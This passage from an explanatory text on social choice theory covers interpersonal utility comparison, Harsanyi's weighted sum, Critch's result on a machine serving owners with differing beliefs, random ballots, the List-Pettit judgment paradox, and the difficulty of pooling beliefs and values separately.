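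Another method scores each person's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. The result depends on which outcomes we include. If the list contains only tea and coffee, Ann and Ben each have 1 unit at stake. If we add a holiday that Ann would love and Ben would find dull, her gain from tea shrinks to a small fraction while his gain from coffee stays the same. The method can also be unfair. Somebody content with cheap food and somebody content only with caviar both score 1 when they get what they like best, though the caviar costs far more.

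Most people think they can compare others' gains and losses, at least roughly. A doctor who treats a broken leg before a bruised thumb does not feel that her comparison is arbitrary. She relies on the patients' faces and injuries, her knowledge of human bodies, and the assumption that similar people feel similar things in similar conditions. That assumption is reasonable, but the patients' choices do not establish it.

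Asking voters for grades instead of rankings has the same difficulty. If everyone grades each candidate from A to E, ranking the candidates by their median grade satisfies versions of all of Arrow's conditions, but this makes sense only if a B means roughly the same to every voter.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under some apparently modest assumptions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. He assumed that every member maximises expected utility, that the group does too, and that they all use the same probabilities. He also assumed that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. It follows that, apart from an arbitrary constant,

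W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

where W is the group's utility, U₁ is the first member's utility and w₁ is that member's weight. If the group also agrees with every unanimous strict preference, no weight needs to be negative.

If each member's expected utility is the same for two gambles, the group must value those gambles equally. The group's value for a gamble therefore depends only on the members' expected utilities. When a coin toss decides between two gambles, each member's expected utility is halfway between its values for the two, and so is the group's. Other odds give a weighted average in the same way. The formula must be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, plus a constant, because no other formula preserves these averages.

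Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. Coffee wins by 3 to 1 on the original scales if both weights are 1, but tea wins by 4 to 3 if Ann's weight is raised to 4. Both sets of weights satisfy all of Harsanyi's assumptions. If we multiply Ann's scale by 5 and divide her weight by 5, the group's ranking stays the same, so "equal weight" has no meaning until someone has fixed a common scale. The theorem is compatible with Arrow's because it concerns one set of goals at a time, so it gives no rule for finding weights when people's goals change.

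Some people also reject the assumption that the group should maximise expected utility. Suppose Ann and Ben have equal weights and equal gains at stake. The weighted sum of their utilities is then the same for tea, coffee and a coin toss between the two. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is better because it gives both people a fair chance. Harsanyi's group cannot prefer the toss, because a group that maximises expected utility values a gamble between two equally good outcomes the same as either outcome.

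### When the members also have different beliefs

Harsanyi assumed shared probabilities, but people who disagree about goals often disagree about facts too. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) examined what happens when two such people build a machine to act for both of them. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will look red to the robot and 10% sure that it will look green, while Bob's probabilities are the reverse.

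| Policy | What Alice expects | What Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Always split the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Give Alice the cake if it looks red and Bob the cake if it looks green | 0.9 · 30 = 27 | 0.9 · 30 = 27 |

Both prefer the second policy, which works like a bet. But a robot that maximised a sum with fixed weights after seeing the cake would not follow that policy, because the cake's colour has no effect on the weights. The robot would give Alice the whole cake only if her share of the total weight was at least 2/3, and Bob the whole cake only if her share was at most 1/3.

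Critch proved that every efficient policy has a different form. He counts a policy as efficient if no other policy would give both people a higher expected utility by their own beliefs. After making observations o, the machine must choose the action that maximises

w₁ · P₁(o) · E₁[U₁|o] + w₂ · P₂(o) · E₂[U₂|o]

P₁(o) is the probability of those observations under the first person's beliefs, given the machine's earlier actions, and E₁[U₁|o] is the utility that person would now expect. The machine judges each person's interests by that person's own beliefs. It also multiplies each person's weight by how well their beliefs predicted its observations. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's, and she gets the whole cake.

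The proof has two steps. First, because the machine can choose between policies at random, the pairs of expected utilities it can achieve form a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Each efficient pair lies on the edge of this region, so it maximizes some weighted sum of the two utilities. Second, we split each person's expected utility by what the machine might observe, which gives the formula. If both people gave the observations the same probability, the weights keep their original ratio. Harsanyi's sum is therefore the special case in which they share all their beliefs.

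*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) compares the machine to someone who settles a bet about whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The two bettors care about the answer only because it determines who gets the money. Similarly, if the two weather forecasters owned such a machine and their goals started with equal weight, the ten days that favoured A by 6.3 to 1 would also give A's goals 6.3 times the weight of B's.

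A's skill at forecasting rain is not evidence that her goals are better. But the formula treats the two people's outlooks as rival hypotheses, in which either A is right about the world and her goals are correct, or the other person is right and his are. Critch calls this link between "is" and "ought" a fiction. He suggests that someone who acted on such a mixture of outlooks might feel that observing the world had answered a moral question.

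The owners still have to bargain over the starting weights. Efficiency does not determine them, since a policy that serves only Alice is also efficient. The proof assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and still do not want to revise their own. They may also have a reason to lie about their beliefs and goals, and the one who loses influence may regret the agreement.

### Markets for predictions and votes for values

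Critch's result might suggest using markets to combine predictions and votes to combine values. Suppose a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow sells for 40 cents. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 70% expects to gain 30 cents per ticket, and her purchases push the price up. If she is usually right, she becomes richer and has more influence on later prices. This works because tomorrow's weather settles who gets paid, whereas no event would settle a ticket that paid $1 if rain was good.

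A vote doesn't need such an event. One kind of vote is a random ballot, in which everyone names a favourite and one ballot is drawn at random to determine the choice. Ann, Ben and Dora would each have a one in three chance of getting their favourite drink. Random ballots avoid Arrow's theorem because they give each option a probability instead of producing a single collective ranking. Over many mornings, each of them would get their way about equally often, although a single person would decide on any one morning.

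A random ballot also gives people a reason to compromise. Suppose Ann and Ben could make a small pot of each drink. On each person's own scale, their favourite is worth 10, the other's favourite 0, and the two small pots together 7. If each votes for their favourite, each expects 5. If both vote for the small pots, each gets 7. They can tell that this is better for both of them without comparing Ann's units with Ben's.

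However, the compromise depends on Ann and Ben trusting each other. If Ben votes for the small pots, Ann expects 8.5 by voting for tea, because she has an even chance of getting 10 or 7. For the same reason, nobody acting alone has a reason to misstate their favourite in a random ballot. Once people bargain, they may also take extreme positions so that they can trade them for concessions.

### Judgements that conflict

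Facts do not make it easy to combine beliefs. List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, discuss a court that must hold a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and he breached it, and not otherwise. Its three judges have these opinions:

| | Was there a valid contract? | Was there a breach? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
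| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority opinions contradict the law that all three accept. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem is not limited to majority voting. Suppose a group judges at least two separate claims, such as "there was a contract" and "there was a breach", as well as whether both are true. They showed that no rule meets all of these conditions:

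- It accepts every combination of complete and consistent individual opinions.
- It treats all members equally.
- It decides each claim only from the members' opinions on that claim, in the same way for every claim.
- It always produces complete and consistent collective opinions, including whatever follows logically from them.

List and Pettit's theorem is related to Arrow's, but neither follows directly from the other. List and Pettit's requires everyone to have equal influence, which is stronger than Arrow's condition that there be no dictator. It also requires the same method for every claim, which is stronger than independence. Unlike Arrow's, it does not need a unanimity condition.

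The court can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the contract and the breach, then deducing the verdict, or by voting only on the verdict. The first procedure finds the defendant liable and the second does not. Because there is a fact about what happened, we can ask which procedure is more often right.

Suppose each judge independently has an 80% chance of being right about the contract and an 80% chance of being right about the breach. A majority is then right about each question about 90% of the time. If the defendant really is liable, deducing the verdict from the majority's answers gets it right about 80% of the time, compared with 70% for voting on the verdict directly. If there was a contract but no breach, voting directly is slightly better, getting it right about 93% of the time compared with 91%. The better procedure depends on the case, but we can compare the two by their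 accuracy. We can't compare voting rules for Ann, Ben and Dora this way, because there is no correct drink.

Arrow's theorem also applies to beliefs. The proof stays the same if we replace each person's preferences with a ranking of hypotheses from most to least likely. The impossibility result depends on the form of the information and the conditions on the rule for combining the rankings, whether those rankings express beliefs or goals.

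### Pooling beliefs and values separately

A group that uses a market for predictions and a vote for values assumes that it can combine its members' probabilities and values separately. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that no general rule for doing this can also respect unanimous preferences between acts, keep any probabilities that everyone shares, and avoid a dictator. Using Savage's theory, Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that if its members' probabilities and utilities differ enough, a group that maximises expected utility and respects unanimous preferences must adopt the preferences of a single member.

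The conflict appears when two men consider a duel. Each thinks he has an 85% chance of winning. Suppose each values winning at 1, dying at −3 and not fighting at 0. Each expects 0.85 · 1 + 0.15 · (−3) = 0.4 from the duel, so both want to fight. If we add their utilities with equal weights, the duel totals 1 − 3 = −2 whoever wins, compared with 0 for not fighting. The group should therefore prefer not to fight, however likely it thinks each man is to win, even though both men prefer the duel.

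The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social choice calls this spurious unanimity, because the two men agree for contradictory reasons. The first man would want to fight only if his chance of winning was above 3/4, and the second only if the first man's chance was below 1/4, so no single probability would make both of them want the duel. The group can therefore reasonably overrule them, which means giving up one of the conditions in Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem.

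Critch's machine avoids the theorem by keeping each person's beliefs together with that person's goals. But the bet on the cake resembles the duel. If we assume Alice's and Bob's utilities are comparable, splitting the cake produces a total utility of 40, while giving it all to one person produces 30, whatever colour the cake is. Both expect to gain from the bet, but at least one of them is wrong about the probabilities.

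The bet looks much better under another interpretation. Suppose Alice and Bob both think the two colours equally likely, but Alice enjoys red cake nine times as much as green and Bob enjoys green nine times as much as red. If Alice values a whole red cake at 54 and a whole green one at 6, she still expects 27 from the bet. If she values half a red cake at 36 and half a green one at 4, she still expects 20 from splitting the cake. The same is true of Bob with the colours reversed. On the same assumption about comparability, the bet now raises the total from 40 to 54 whichever colour the cake is.

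The two interpretations fit the same choices because, as with Ruth's tickets, we can move a factor between probability and utility without changing their product. Critch's formula contains only that product, so the robot acts the same way under both. But under the first interpretation it rewards the better forecaster, and under the second it gives the cake to the person who will enjoy it more. An observer has to separate the people's beliefs from their goals before judging whether the agreement is good.

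### Are beliefs any easier to compare?

An objector could say that people's initial probabilities are as incomparable as their values. Probabilities share a scale, since everyone gives a certain event a probability of 1, but this doesn't determine how much each person's opinion should count, just as setting everyone's best outcome at 1 doesn't determine how much each person's goals should count. If forecaster A gives rain 70% and B gives it 40%, equal weights produce a pooled forecast of 55%, while giving A three quarters of the weight produces 62.5%. Before any rain has fallen, nothing observable favours either set of weights. In Jeffrey's theory, an agent's ranking may not even determine how much of it is due to beliefs and how much to desires.

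This is a good objection to the claim that beliefs come with natural weights, but events can correct those weights. Suppose someone begins by favouring B over A by 1,000 to 1, and it then rains on 70 of the next 100 days. That evidence favours A by about 10⁸ to 1, so the odds end up at about 100,000 to 1 in A's favour. A group that began with equal weights would reach almost the same forecast. But if Ann and Ben disagree about how much tea matters compared with coffee, 100 more mornings will provide no similar evidence.

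The reply has limits. A group that must decide today cannot wait for 100 days of weather, and when the group is predicting a one-off event, its starting weights may matter almost as much as they do for values. If A and B are both wrong, the evidence may lead the group to trust one of them only because the other was worse. Evidence also cannot distinguish between two theories that make the same predictions. In those cases the group has to choose its weights on other grounds, just as it does for goals.

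Markets do not isolate beliefs completely either. Ruth loses her income when it rains, so she might pay more for a ticket on rain than her probability alone would justify. If many traders are in her position, the price will be higher than any of their estimates of the chance of rain. Comparing prices with the weather over many days would reveal this bias, so even an imperfect market can be corrected in a way that a vote on values cannot.

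A moral realist could say that votes about values can also be correct or incorrect. If so, a majority of voters who judged independently, and who were each more likely than not to be correct, would usually be right. But to check whether voters are reliable about what is good, we would need some questions about value whose answers everyone already agreed on, whereas we can check whether judges are reliable about contracts by looking at cases in which the facts later came out.

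### What Arrow's theorem says about inferring goals

Arrow's theorem is about combining people's rankings, which it takes as given. It does not address whether an observer can infer one agent's goal. If Ben is the only person drinking from the pot, we can simply use his ranking. This satisfies every condition except non-dictatorship, and violating that condition is unobjectionable when the coffee is only for him. An observer would still be unable to tell whether Ben wanted the coffee, even if nobody else existed.

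Someone might still use the theorem to study a single person whose reasons conflict. Kenneth May suggested in 1954 that people sometimes choose whichever option is better on more criteria. A person could choose an apple over a pear because it is cheaper and keeps longer, then a pear over a plum and a plum over an apple, each time because the chosen fruit is better on two of three criteria. The criteria then play the same role as Condorcet's voters. This would explain the shopper's cycle, but an observer would still need evidence that she chooses this way.

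The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argued in 2020 that Arrow's theorem also limits attempts to interpret someone's words correctly by combining several criteria. A similar worry could arise for goals if one criterion favoured simple explanations and another favoured charitable ones. Whether the theorem applies depends on whether its conditions are reasonable for criteria. Susan Hurley argued in the 1980s that some of these conditions are unreasonable when the criteria are moral values. Unlike a person's preferences, which can change, a moral value can rank a given set of options in only one way, so the rule for combining values doesn't need to handle every possible combination of rankings. Even where the theorem applies, it limits how we can combine the criteria and does not show that behaviour fits many goals.

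An observer who infers a goal from behaviour finds too many goals that fit, while a group looking for a rule that meets Arrow's conditions finds none. In both cases, the available information leaves out something that the answer depends on. Nora's and Omar's walks did not show whether the climb or the view mattered to them, and Ann's and Ben's choices do not show whose gain is larger. An observer can fill the first gap by assuming a reward for one action in each state, and a group can fill the second by assuming a common unit of welfare. The choices that people have already made cannot show whether either assumption is wrong.
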